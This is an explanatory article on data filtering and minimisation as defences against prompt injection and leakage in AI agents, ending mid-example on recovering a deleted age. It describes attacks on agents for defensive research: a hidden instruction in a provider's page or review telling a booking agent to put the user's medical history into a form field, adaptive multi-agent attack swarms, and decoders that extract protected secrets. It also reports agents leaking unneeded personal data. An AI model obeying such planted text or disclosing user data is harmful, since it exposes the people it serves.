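# Data filtering and knowledge minimisation as defences against prompt injection and data leakage

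## Where an AI system holds information and how attackers reach it

Data filtering and knowledge minimisation are two ways to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer by limiting the information it learns or handles. Data filtering removes material from what a system learns from, or from what it reads and sends while it works. Knowledge minimisation means training a model so that it never learns facts or skills it does not need for its intended use. Both resemble data minimisation, an older principle of data protection law. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) summarises that principle as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. For an AI system, this means keeping, showing or sending only the data that a stated task needs.

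Developers use these methods against two problems. Data leakage is the disclosure of information to someone who should not have it. Prompt injection is an attack in which a third party places instructions in content that a model reads, to replace the user's instructions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second in its August 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Recorded incidents support the ranking of disclosure, but prompt injection would miss the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says security teams already work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases become public.

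### Weights and context

These systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to predict text from a very large body of examples. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers, and everything the model has learned is stored in them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this parametric memory. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the ability to recite facts emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text. The weights contain no entry for a given person that an engineer could look up and delete, but a model can sometimes reproduce a passage of its training text, which researchers call memorisation.

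The context is the text and other input a model is given when it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", distinct from the data used in training. Current flagship Claude models accept up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The user types only part of the context. The application adds its own instructions, documents it has retrieved, and notes the model wrote in earlier conversations. If a user mentions a preference in one conversation, the model may write it down, and the application then inserts the note into a later conversation before the user's first message. The context can therefore contain personal data that the user has not mentioned in the current conversation.

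An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web search, a calendar or a booking service. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only produces a structured request. Outside software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model uses that result to choose its next step, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

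This loop creates security risks because whatever a tool returns enters the context, no matter who wrote it, and every request the model makes can carry data out. Lahjouji and Colaco list the places where an agent can leak data: the queries it constructs, the results it handles, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, the notes it writes to memory and its final answer. The operator of a simple chatbot could inspect the answer before the user saw it, but no single checkpoint covers all the places where an agent can leak.

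### Leaks from training and leaks at run time

An AI system can leak information from its weights, as when a model recites a private phone number from a web page in its training data, or from its context, as when an assistant includes a user's diagnosis in an email to a hotel. Deleting the web page from the training data protects a model only if it happens before training, because later deletion does not change the weights. The diagnosis can be removed at any time before the assistant sends it.

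Research has concentrated on the weights. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 papers on privacy in AI from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, 43.6% with exposure of whole chat transcripts, for instance through a breach at the provider, and only 2.0% with leakage through agents. Mireshghallah and Li argue that this distribution of attention poorly matches the harm. They consider verbatim leakage of pretraining data an overrated threat, since extraction usually requires text that appeared many times. They worry more about fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller dataset, because the model trains on the same examples repeatedly and those examples often come from users.

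What a user puts in the context may also end up in the weights of a later model. Mireshghallah and Li report that in 2025 the major providers trained on consumer conversations unless users opted out.

### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) explains that when this sequence contains both the user's request and the text of a web page, the model cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. He coined the term in 2022, naming the attack after SQL injection, an older technique in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

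*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the prompt, which the system trusts, from the data, which comes from outside in retrieved documents, web pages and tool output. A prompt injection attack succeeds if the model treats something in the data as an instruction to follow rather than as material to process.

Researchers use the term "prompt injection" differently. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use it for both "direct" injections, which the user types, and "indirect" ones, which arrive in third-party data, though they note that some researchers separate the two. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, use it only for instructions from a third party and call attacks by the user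 jailbreaks. The narrower meaning is the useful one for removal, because a defender can try to delete a third party's instruction from a web page and leave the user's request alone, whereas in a jailbreak the request itself is the attack.

Attackers also use prompt injection for purposes other than stealing data, such as steering an agent towards a more expensive product or making it delete a file. To steal data, they need the agent to read the hostile text, have access to private data and have a way to send it out.

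### A restaurant booking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for Friday evening. The assistant has a record of the user's name, phone number, peanut allergy, medical history and home address. To make the booking, it reads the restaurant's web page, which may contain an injected instruction, and fills in a form.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses a restaurant booking to show what a privacy-conscious agent should do. The agent should give the restaurant a name or phone number, but refuse to disclose health conditions beyond dietary restrictions or allergies. The paper models the user's data as a vault of labelled entries, where the label "dietary restrictions" might have the value "peanut allergy". Whether an entry is private can depend on the task. For example, a doctor's surgery may need the medical history that a restaurant should never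 see.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a provider's description could contain a hidden instruction telling a booking assistant to put the user's data in the booking's comments field. An otherwise ordinary reservation would then disclose the user's medical history. A restaurant might not be to blame for such an instruction, since an attacker could pose as a customer and hide it in a review.

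A page that contains no attack can also cause a leak. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models with publicly available weights on simulated bookings in 16 domains, such as restaurant tables, for fictional users with 12 personal details each. Adding two "recommended" fields that the service did not need raised the share of bookings that sent an unnecessary detail from 2.4% to 58%. When a planted review contained a request for two personal details, the provider received at least one of them in 41% of cases, compared with 0.7% without the review. In these tests, optional fields therefore led to leaks at least as often as the attack did. The rates may not apply to the strongest assistants, because Liu did not test the leading closed models and set extended reasoning to off or low in the models that have it.

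### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, for example getting the medical history into the booking form. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes, whether or not it is under attack. Either measure can be misleading on its own. Bagdasarian and colleagues reasonably count an agent as robust if it declines the adversary's question or gives a false answer, but an assistant that never says anything would be perfectly secure by that standard, even though it would complete no bookings.

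An attack's success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A static attack uses text written beforehand. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries something, looks at the result and revises the attack to suit the particular defence. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, automated this with a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the group succeeded in 34% of scenarios against the most resistant target, which was Gemini 4 Argon itself. After the first 150 tries, the rate was 13%. Against each of the six other models, the group succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios when it used all 320 tries. The researchers had turned off the extra defences that normally surround the Gemini models. They counted a scenario as a success for the attacker if any one try worked, so the rate can only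 rise with more tries, and it means little unless the number of tries is also given.

### Four premises

If the assistant never receives the medical history, no instruction on the restaurant's page can extract it. If the instruction never reaches the assistant, the assistant cannot obey it. This is the case for removal, and it depends on four premises:

1. A system cannot disclose or act on what it does not have.
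2. It is possible to tell in advance what a task needs.
3. Deleting an item deletes the information it carried.
4. The component that does the removing withstands an adversary.

A system cannot disclose information it does not have, but this is true only if "have" is defined broadly. An assistant with no medical history in its context still has that history if one of its tools can open the user's health records. It also has whatever the model learned in training and whatever it can infer from the rest. Similarly, a system cannot obey an injected instruction that never reaches it, but it can still behave badly without one, as the bookings with forms that asked for too much information show.

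A model can disclose a secret without stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. When asked for the number directly, the models refused in all 160 trials. The researchers then made harmless, unrelated requests and passed the replies to a decoder, a small model trained on replies that the same target had produced while holding numbers the researchers had chosen. The best decoders recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and complete four-digit secrets from Opus 82% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model avoids the value it must protect, and that this avoidance leaves a trace in its replies. For the attack to work, the attacker must know how long the secret is, and the model's instructions must single out the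 value to protect. For two of the eight models, the decoders did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

Fairoze and colleagues frame such leaks as a guessing game, which also gives the premise an exact form. Let *c* be the context and φ(*c*) a yes-or-no fact about it, such as whether the user has a peanut allergy. The attacker sends some prompts, reads the replies and guesses φ(*c*). No attacker can gain anything from the replies if, for every prompt *p* and reply *r*,

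P(*r* | *p*, φ(*c*) = 0) = P(*r* | *p*, φ(*c*) = 1).

The condition requires the model to be exactly as likely to give each reply whether or not the user has the allergy. Refusing to name the allergy does not guarantee this, but removing it from the context does, provided that nothing else the system can access depends on it.

The list of information a task needs must be drawn up before any outsider's text can influence it. In Bagdasarian and colleagues' design, the user states the task before the agent contacts the third party, and any later change of task goes back to the user. The list must include everything the booking requires and little else. Deciding what is required takes a standard such as contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. The name and phone number clearly belong on the list, but the home address is needed only if the order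 is a delivery. The allergy belongs there if the user wants the kitchen to know. The user has to be asked about some details; in 43% of Liu's test situations, the service needed something that the user wanted to approve first. Users also add requirements partway through, so a list made in advance works only if the task doesn't change or the list can be extended in a way the attacker cannot use.

Deleting an item removes the information only if no copy or proxy remains. A proxy is other data from which someone can infer what was deleted. If "peanut allergy" is deleted from a user's profile, a prescription for an adrenaline injector in the medical history still points to a severe allergy. A note saved from an earlier conversation can also bring back a detail that the user has since deleted from the profile. Mireshghallah and Li report that a December 2024 web archive used by AI developers for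 training contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, so deleting a single page would not have removed them.

These defences also assume that the component doing the deleting can withstand an adversary. A minimiser removes private data that a task does not need, before an agent sees or sends it. A sanitiser removes suspected injected instructions from content before an agent reads it. The minimiser in AirGapAgent selects data before the third party has said anything, so it is out of the adversary's reach. A sanitiser has to read the attacker's text in order to clean it. DataFilter, for example, is a small language model that takes in the user's instruction and the outside data, and returns the data with the suspected injections removed. The attacker can write text to fool the filter as well as the agent behind it. A sanitiser must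 therefore delete the right things nearly every time, even as an attacker revises the text to get past it. Willison remarks of commercial products that advertise a 95% catch rate that 95% is a failing grade in web application security.

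## Deciding what a task needs

A minimiser can remove unneeded data only if someone can tell what the task needs. At least three standards exist for judging this, and they can lead to different decisions about the same piece of data. Under data protection law, an organisation needs data if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose without that data. Engineers who build predictive models keep data that makes predictions more accurate. Under contextual integrity, data may flow only in ways that fit the setting.

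### Legal necessity

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Under the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Principles of Data Protection*, this means an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means.

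In January 2025 the EU's highest court applied the standard to a single field on a form. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the French company SNCF Connect required people buying train tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame", and the association Mousse objected. The Court held that data is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to performing the contract properly. Personalising messages by title did not meet that test, because the company could address everyone with a neutral phrase.

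The legal standard depends on who defines the purpose. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, note that companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", which almost any data can serve. *Data Minimization*, by the American privacy group EPIC, describes a narrower rule, under which a company may use only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the product or service the person requested. Agents make this rule easier to apply because the user states a task. Kochar and colleagues therefore want minimisation to follow the task the user authorised rather than the purpose the company chose.

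### Usefulness for a prediction

In machine learning, engineers can measure how useful data is, usually by the accuracy of the resulting model. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of data minimisation in the field, uses the example of a hospital that collects patient data to predict a disease. A laboratory result is worth keeping if the model is less accurate without it.

This standard ignores the setting. A restaurant that wants to predict which customers will not turn up might find that home addresses improve its forecast, but it does not need an address to give someone a table. The standard also has no natural stopping point, because if any gain in accuracy counts as a need, almost everything is necessary. Staab and colleagues note that the law sets a strict limit, whereas in practice engineers trade privacy against accuracy by degrees.

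Measuring accuracy can also understate what a model needs. If two columns of a dataset contain much the same information, an engineer can drop either one without losing accuracy, but dropping both makes the predictions worse. The same overlap affects privacy. Staab and colleagues call it naive to measure risk by counting the features an adversary can see, because one feature may reveal another.

### Contextual integrity

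Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) ties the protection of privacy to the norms of particular settings. In medicine, for example, it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*).

Contextual integrity describes each flow of information by five parameters. When an assistant tells a restaurant about a user's peanut allergy, the assistant is the sender, the restaurant is the recipient, the user is the subject and the allergy is the type of information. The fifth parameter, the transmission principle, sets the terms of the flow, such as an understanding that the restaurant will use the information only to prepare the meal. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a flow respects contextual integrity only when all five parameters conform to the norms of the setting.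 Telling the same restaurant about the same allergy could still violate those norms if the restaurant then sold the information to an insurer.

Someone has to supply those norms. *Privacy Conductor* describes researchers who took them from legislation and others who derived them by surveying people about short scenarios. Bagdasarian and colleagues consider defining norms an open problem, and in AirGapAgent they instead use a short instruction about what to share.

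An information flow can also be acceptable without being necessary. Few people would object if a restaurant learned a customer's first language, but the restaurant can usually take a booking without this information. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore combines contextual integrity with minimisation, requiring a disclosure to be both appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the user's task. A postal address meets both requirements when the task is to arrange a delivery, but may not when the task is to get help with a product.

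Agents do not yet apply such distinctions reliably. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents, calendars and other applications. The agents leaked information in 32.5% to 94.4% of single runs. The average leak rate was 84.7% for personal preferences and 76.5% for booking details, compared with 17.1% for credit card information. These differences are consistent with agents judging data mainly by how sensitive it usually is, and paying too little attention to who was receiving it and why.

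### The booking, field by field

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a form-filling assistant that applies contextual integrity to each field separately. It first writes an "information-flow card" that identifies the people or organisations involved, the type of data and the purpose, and then decides whether to share the field. The same procedure works for the restaurant booking. Suppose the user's medical history includes the peanut allergy diagnosis, a record of a severe reaction and the test results that confirmed its cause. The table compares the restaurant with an allergy clinic.

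| Data | Restaurant booking | Allergy clinic booking |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Needed | Needed |
| Phone number | Needed, unless the restaurant can confirm another way | Needed, unless the clinic can confirm another way |
| Peanut allergy | Needed if the user wants the kitchen to know | Needed |
| Diagnosis behind the allergy | Not needed | Needed by the specialist |
| Rest of the medical history | Not needed | Only the parts that bear on the allergy |
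| Home address | Not needed for a table | Needed if the clinic registers patients by address |
| Salary | Not needed | Not needed |

A practical way to fill in such a table is to consider whether the information would change what the recipient does. A kitchen that knows about the allergy can keep peanuts away from the meal, but the test results would not change how it cooks. The word "allergy" matters because a kitchen may take less care over a request for "no peanuts" if it assumes the customer merely dislikes them.

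At the clinic, the data needed depends on who receives it. The specialist needs the diagnosis and may need to know about medicines that interfere with allergy tests. A receptionist who is only arranging a time may need only the type of appointment. A rule that treated all health data as private would therefore hide the allergy from the kitchen, while a rule that let any clinic receive health data would give the receptionist too much.

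### Minimisation as an optimisation

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, write minimisation as an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to reveal as little as possible while the result stays good enough. Let *x* be a user's message containing *n* sensitive details. The system chooses an action for each detail, and *a* is the list of those choices. The changed message is τ(*x*; *a*). F is the model that answers it, and R is a step that puts the original details back into the answer wherever a substitute appears. The problem is to choose *a* so as to

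maximise Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(*x*; *a*)))) ≥ γ.

Priv measures how well the changed message protects the user, Util measures the quality of the restored answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality.

Other methods instead fix a limit on disclosure and then get the best result they can within it. When a task needs something very private, it may fail under such a limit, whereas requiring a minimum level of utility lets it succeed if it can but allows any information to be disclosed. If the answer is not good enough without the diagnosis, the solution includes the diagnosis, whoever the recipient is. Contextual integrity could supply the missing constraint by ruling out inappropriate flows before the optimisation starts.

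### Searching for the least revealing prompt

Zhou and colleagues allow three actions. Redacting replaces a detail with a placeholder, so that "New York" becomes a label for an unnamed location. Abstracting replaces it with something vaguer, such as "a city in the U.S.". Retaining leaves it alone. Redaction ranks as the most protective action and retention as the least. The search then has two stages:

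1. Test each detail separately, by redacting it and then abstracting it while the rest of the message stays the same. If the answer fails both times, retain that detail from then on.
2. Start with the most protective version of the message that the first stage allows. If the answer fails, create new versions that each relax one detail by one step, from redacted to abstracted or from abstracted to retained. Keep trying the most private version left, and stop at the first that works.

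In slides on the study, Zhou and colleagues apply this to a request for a travel plan. The user is flying from Houston to visit San Francisco and Yosemite National Park in California, leaving January 25th and returning January 28th. Redacting either destination made the answer fail, so the second stage began by describing both vaguely and redacting everything else, which also failed. The version that worked named Yosemite, described San Francisco and Houston vaguely, and left out California and both dates.

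This example also shows two limits of the method. Leaving out California protected nothing, because Yosemite is in California. A plan written without the dates cannot allow for the park's winter road closures, so the result depends heavily on how strictly someone judges the answer.

A small model trained for the purpose picks the more private of two versions. Its choices matched human judgements 71% of the time, and 89% of the time on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed with each other. More than half of the pairs fell below that level of agreement, so people often differ about which version reveals less.

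### How much the search could remove

The researchers ran the search on 315 messages that people had sent to chatbots and 218 multiple-choice questions from medical and legal datasets. For the chatbot messages, GPT-4o judged whether each answer still covered the user's key points. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right answer five times in a row. For four of the nine models, the table gives the shares of sensitive details that the search redacted and retained. The search abstracted the rest.

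| Model | Chatbot messages: redacted | Chatbot messages: retained | Multiple choice: redacted | Multiple choice: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 5.7% | 97.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 14.0% | 97.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 18.1% | 91.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 69.7% | 32.1% | 56.2% |

The strongest models needed the least information. This is convenient because people usually use them through a company's servers, whereas the smallest models can run on the user's own device, where disclosure matters less.

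The figures measure what a model needs to write an answer, after which software can put the user's name back in. They do not mean that an assistant could leave 86% of a user's details out of a booking, because the restaurant still has to receive the name.

The multiple-choice results may also understate how much information a model needs. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, the search deleted 87% of the health details from medical exam questions and the model still chose the right answers. Some of those details were probably irrelevant, but the model may also have seen the questions in training, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge could affect the results. If it did, the model was relying on information in its weights that the search could not remove.

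To check whether the remaining text gave the details away, the researchers had two other language models, a Llama 3.1 model and Gemini 1.5 Flash, guess what was missing. Across the four datasets, these models recovered between 2.7% and 7.7% of redacted details and between 5.6% and 14.9% of abstracted ones. Both are much weaker than current models, and they were given only one message at a time. A stronger attacker, or one that knew more about the user, would probably recover more.

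### Predicting the minimum

The search is more useful for measuring how much a message could leave out than for protecting the message. For chatbot messages, it compares the model's answer to each version with its answer to the original, so running it on a company's servers would disclose everything it was supposed to hide. A working minimiser has to predict what is necessary without trying every version.

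Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could predict in a single attempt the minimum information a task needs. Most predictions shared more than the minimum the search had found for GPT-5. The models tended to abstract details that they could have redacted, even though their instructions ranked redaction as more protective. On the legal questions, the search had redacted 401 of 402 details for GPT-4.1, but the model itself redacted none and abstracted 95%. Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking turned off, redacted 7% and retained 48%, although the search had been able to redact all the details. GPT-5 came much closer, redacting 87% compared with the search's 99%.

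Some predictions hid more than the search did and still produced an acceptable answer, so the search does not always find the true minimum. Even so, the results caution against building a minimiser by simply asking a language model which details matter. A developer can instead train a model for the job, as *Minim* (2026) does for agents that read web pages through the accessibility tree, the structured outline that screen readers use. The model learns to separate the parts of a page that a task needs from sensitive content that the task does not need, and passes on only the needed parts.

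### Open-ended requests

An agent needs only a few details to make a booking, but the user's tastes, budget, friends and health could all improve its response to "plan my weekend". Working out what data a request in ordinary language requires is one of the unsolved challenges that Kochar and colleagues list for minimisation in agents. The legal standard is little help because it assumes that someone specified the purpose when collecting the data.

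*Say Something Else* (2026) recommends working out how much information is sufficient for the recipient. A detail may be suitable for a close friend, risky to tell a manager and unnecessary in a conversation about housing. An open-ended request may not have a recipient yet, so an assistant could split it into parts. For example, it could first use the user's tastes and budget to choose a restaurant, without sharing them with any outside business, and then book a table using the standard fields. The company that runs the model would still see the tastes and budget unless the first part ran on the user's own device.

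### Needs that appear midway

Halfway through the booking, the restaurant may ask for a card number to secure a deposit. Kochar and colleagues describe the difficulty as giving an agent the least access it needs, without burdening the user, when nobody knows at the start exactly what it will need. If the agent has the card number from the beginning, the minimiser has achieved little. If the agent asks about every new field, users may learn to approve requests without reading them, as many do with website consent banners.

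Existing products rely more on approval than on minimisation. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI products. A setting that requires approval before an agent acts was relevant to 28 of them, and 19 of those had one. Only 7 of the 30 offered a way to filter or mask sensitive data.

The deposit request also creates a security problem, because an attacker could ask for a card number in the same way. AirGapAgent refers a change like this to the user. The user could also set a rule beforehand, such as allowing the assistant to pay deposits up to a certain amount. Keeping the decision with the user is harder when they ask the assistant to follow the steps in a clinic's email, because the email then defines the task.

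### Data that matters only in combination

Sometimes a task needs one of two details but not both. If a message gives a person's age and date of birth, a test that removes one at a time will find that neither is necessary. The second stage of Zhou and colleagues' search avoids this mistake by testing combinations, but their number grows quickly. Ten details with three possible actions each give 59,049 versions of a message.

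Details that seem harmless separately can also reveal something private when combined. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses how bare GPS coordinates can escape contextual norms entirely because they appear to have no meaning. Yet a few weeks of coordinates can show where someone sleeps and which clinic they visit.

An assistant can give an outsider a similar picture without sending any private fields. Suppose it arranges a series of dinners and turns down every Thursday the restaurant offers. It has to refuse those dates to do its job, but together the refusals suggest a regular commitment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such leaks accumulate over many messages, and that controls on individual messages are only a partial solution. A minimiser would have to judge each new message together with everything the recipient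 already had.

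## Removing records and features from a dataset

Premise 3 is that deleting an item also deletes the information it carried. Tables are good for testing this because researchers know exactly which values they deleted and can check an attacker's guesses against them.

The main experiments come from *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024). Their slides on the work include a table of four patients that shows whether each has a genetic marker for cancer. After the names are deleted, one row still shows that a 27-year-old woman in postcode 117068 has the marker. A public voter list shows that the woman of that age in that postcode is Alice, so anyone with both the table and the list can learn that Alice has the marker.

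### Five kinds of removal

Staab and colleagues' 2025 review classifies removal by what happens to the data. The table applies the main kinds to a hospital's patient records.

| Removal | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping records | Delete half the patients | Everything about the other half |
| Suppressing a feature | Delete the age column | Columns that correlate with age |
| Generalising a feature | Replace 34 with 30–39 | The range |
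| Perturbing a feature | Add random error to each age, or swap ages between patients | Approximate ages, or real ages in the wrong rows |
| Encoding | Convert each row into a list of numbers with a neural network | Whatever the numbers capture |

Removing records protects only the people whose records are removed. It can increase the risk for people whose records remain, because training for the same amount of time on fewer records repeats each one more often, which makes the model more likely to memorise it.

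Suppression and generalisation reduce the information a dataset holds about each person. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from tax administration. Norway's tax authority reported using only 30 of the 500 variables it had considered for detecting errors. Another tax agency was fined €2.75 million after using citizenship to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims, when knowing whether the applicant was a resident would have worked as well.

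How much a generalised value reveals depends on which original values are grouped together. Suppose a medical test has four possible results, and only patients with results 1 or 2 need medication. Grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 reveals who needs it, whereas grouping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 does not. Both groupings are equally coarse, so they get the same score on a privacy measure based only on coarseness. The more private grouping is also useless to a model that must predict who needs medication.

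An older standard, k-anonymity, requires every combination of identifying attributes in the dataset, such as age and postcode, to appear in at least *k* rows. An attacker who knows a person's attributes then has at most a 1/*k* chance of picking that person's row. But if all the matching rows list the same diagnosis, the attacker learns the diagnosis without knowing which row is the right one.

### When the removal happens

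Removal can stop only adversaries who gain access to the data afterwards. Staab and colleagues' review distinguishes six adversaries by what they can see. In its hospital example, a cloud company trains the model that predicts disease, and the hospital later sends the company new patients' data for predictions.

| Adversary | What the adversary sees | Latest useful point for removal |
|---|---|---|
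| T-Collect | Training data as patients submit it | Before it leaves the patient |
| T-Preprocess | Training data after the hospital has prepared it | During the hospital's preparation |
| I-Collect | A new patient's data on its way to the hospital | Before it leaves the patient |
| I-Preprocess | A new patient's data after preparation | During the hospital's preparation |
| A-Store | Data the hospital keeps | Before storage |
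| A-Model | The trained model | During training |

If the hospital deletes ages before sending its table to the cloud company, the company never receives them. Someone who intercepts the patients' forms can still see the ages, and so can a thief who copies the hospital's storage, unless the hospital has deleted the ages there too. Leaving age off the form protects against all three adversaries.

Protecting data at an early stage usually protects it at later stages too, but not always. Patients could encrypt their data in a way that lets the company train on it without decrypting it. Nobody at the company would see the records, but the model would be the same as one trained on the original data, so an adversary with access to it would learn just as much. In federated learning, patients' devices send model updates instead of records, but researchers have extracted complete training examples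 from such updates.

Removing data at the source also requires someone to know beforehand which data the model does not need. Staab and colleagues' 2023 paper proposes first collecting full details from a small group and using them to choose ranges that can replace exact values. Everyone else then fills in a form that offers only those ranges. In one example, a broad age group and highest diploma could replace exact age, educational status and citizenship with little loss of accuracy.

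### How much Ganesh and colleagues could remove

Ganesh and colleagues studied removal after collection, as protection against someone who obtains the reduced table in a data breach. They treated each cell as a separate decision, since a detail that matters for one person may be irrelevant for another. Let **X** be a table with a row for each person and **Y** the labels that a model should predict. **B** is a grid of the same shape as **X**, with a 1 for each cell to keep. The problem is to choose **B** so as to

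minimise ‖**B**‖₁ subject to *J*(θ_min; **X**, **Y**) − *J*(θ_full; **X**, **Y**) ≤ α.

‖**B**‖₁ is the number of cells kept, and *J* is a model's average error on the original data. θ_full is the model trained on the whole table, and θ_min is the model trained on only the cells kept. α is the largest acceptable increase in error.

An exact solution is out of reach, because each pattern of deletions calls for a newly trained model. The researchers therefore compared six practical methods:

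- Feature selection deletes the columns that correlate least with the label.
- Random subsampling deletes whole rows at random.
- Individualised random subsampling deletes single cells at random.
- Approximating the target utility uses a model trained on the full table to estimate how much each deletion would increase the error, and deletes the cells that matter least.
- Modelling the target utility trains many models on tables with random gaps. It scores each cell by comparing the average error with and without it.
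- The evolutionary algorithm starts with random patterns of deletion and trains a model on each. It keeps the best patterns, combines and alters them, and repeats the process.

The two main datasets were 1,797 images of handwritten digits, in which each pixel counted as a feature, and records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. The researchers also used data on wine, newsgroup posts, and people's income and employment.

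Much of the data was unnecessary for prediction. The evolutionary algorithm cut the bank data to 18.75% of its original size with a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% with a 5% drop. The simple methods also removed a lot of data. Feature selection worked well on the digit images because the pixels around the edge are always blank.

When the researchers ran the evolutionary algorithm five times on the bank data, keeping a quarter of the cells each time, no two results shared more than 25.51% of the cells they kept. This complicates a legal standard that limits data to what is "necessary", because very different selections can serve the purpose equally well and may expose different things about people.

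### How much risk remained

In the re-identification attack, the attacker had the complete original records and tried to match each one to its row in the reduced table by comparing the cells that remained. Each record scored 1 if the attacker ranked the correct row first, 1/2 if second, and so on, and the overall score was the average across all records.

On the digits, the score stayed close to 1 for most methods even when only about 20% of the data remained. At that level, a 64-pixel image still has about 13 pixels, and their exact shades are often enough to tell it from the others. The bank data has far fewer columns, and the risk fell more as the table shrank, though not always in proportion.

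The test favoured the attacker by assuming they already had a person's complete record. Such an attacker gains little from finding the matching row, except proof that the person was in the dataset and any label attached to the row. A real attacker would usually know less and make more mistakes. But the cancer example needed only three known attributes, so even a much weaker attacker can put a person at risk.

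In the reconstruction attack, the attacker filled in the missing cells using averages and correlations from a separate, public half of the dataset. Ganesh and colleagues scored each record as e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between the real record and the reconstructed one, so a perfect reconstruction scored 1. The risk remained substantial even in the smallest tables. Some of the measured risk comes from the scoring method, since filling every gap with an average also scores above zero. But the attacker could still restore much of the digit images after the evolutionary algorithm had deleted half the data.

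A method could do well against one attack and badly against the other. Approximating the target utility kept re-identification risk more closely in line with the size of the bank table than the other optimisation methods did, but left higher reconstruction risks on both datasets. The digits were harder to protect from re-identification than the bank data but easier to protect from reconstruction, probably because their pixels vary more.

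### Why feature selection did not hide people

Feature selection kept the models reasonably accurate but failed to reduce re-identification risk effectively on any of the datasets. It deletes a column because the column says little about the label, without considering whether the remaining columns identify people. Ganesh and colleagues derive the cost of deleting a set of columns *S* for a simplified case in which the columns are independent and all the data follow a normal distribution. The lowest achievable mean squared error rises by

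Σ Cov(*y*, *x*ᵢ)² / σᵢ², summed over the columns *i* in *S*.

Cov(*y*, *x*ᵢ) measures how column *i* varies with the label, and σᵢ² is the column's variance. Deleting columns unrelated to the label has almost no effect on prediction. The formula has no term for how unusual a person's remaining values are. An exact account balance, for instance, may help predict whether a customer will accept an offer, so feature selection would keep it at full precision, even if no other customer has the same balance.

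Random subsampling reduced re-identification risk much more reliably, because an attacker cannot find a row that has been removed. It does not protect the people whose rows remain.

Ganesh and colleagues also tried considering privacy when choosing which cells to delete. They gave each cell the score **B** + β**V**, where **B** is 1 if the original method kept the cell and 0 otherwise, and **V** is a privacy score for the column. They gave a low **V** to columns with many distinct values when defending against re-identification, and to columns that correlated strongly with the others when defending against reconstruction. They then deleted the cells with the lowest scores. With β set to 1.5, re-identification risk on the digits data fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy, while reconstruction risk fell less. The change also helped on the bank data but not on the employment data,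 perhaps because they had not found the right β for it.

### Recovering a deleted age

The reconstruction attack works because a deleted column's proxies stay in the table. Suppose a bank deletes its customers' ages but keeps how many years they have worked and how many years they have been customers. The figures below are invented, but Ganesh and colleagues' attacker used the same calculation.

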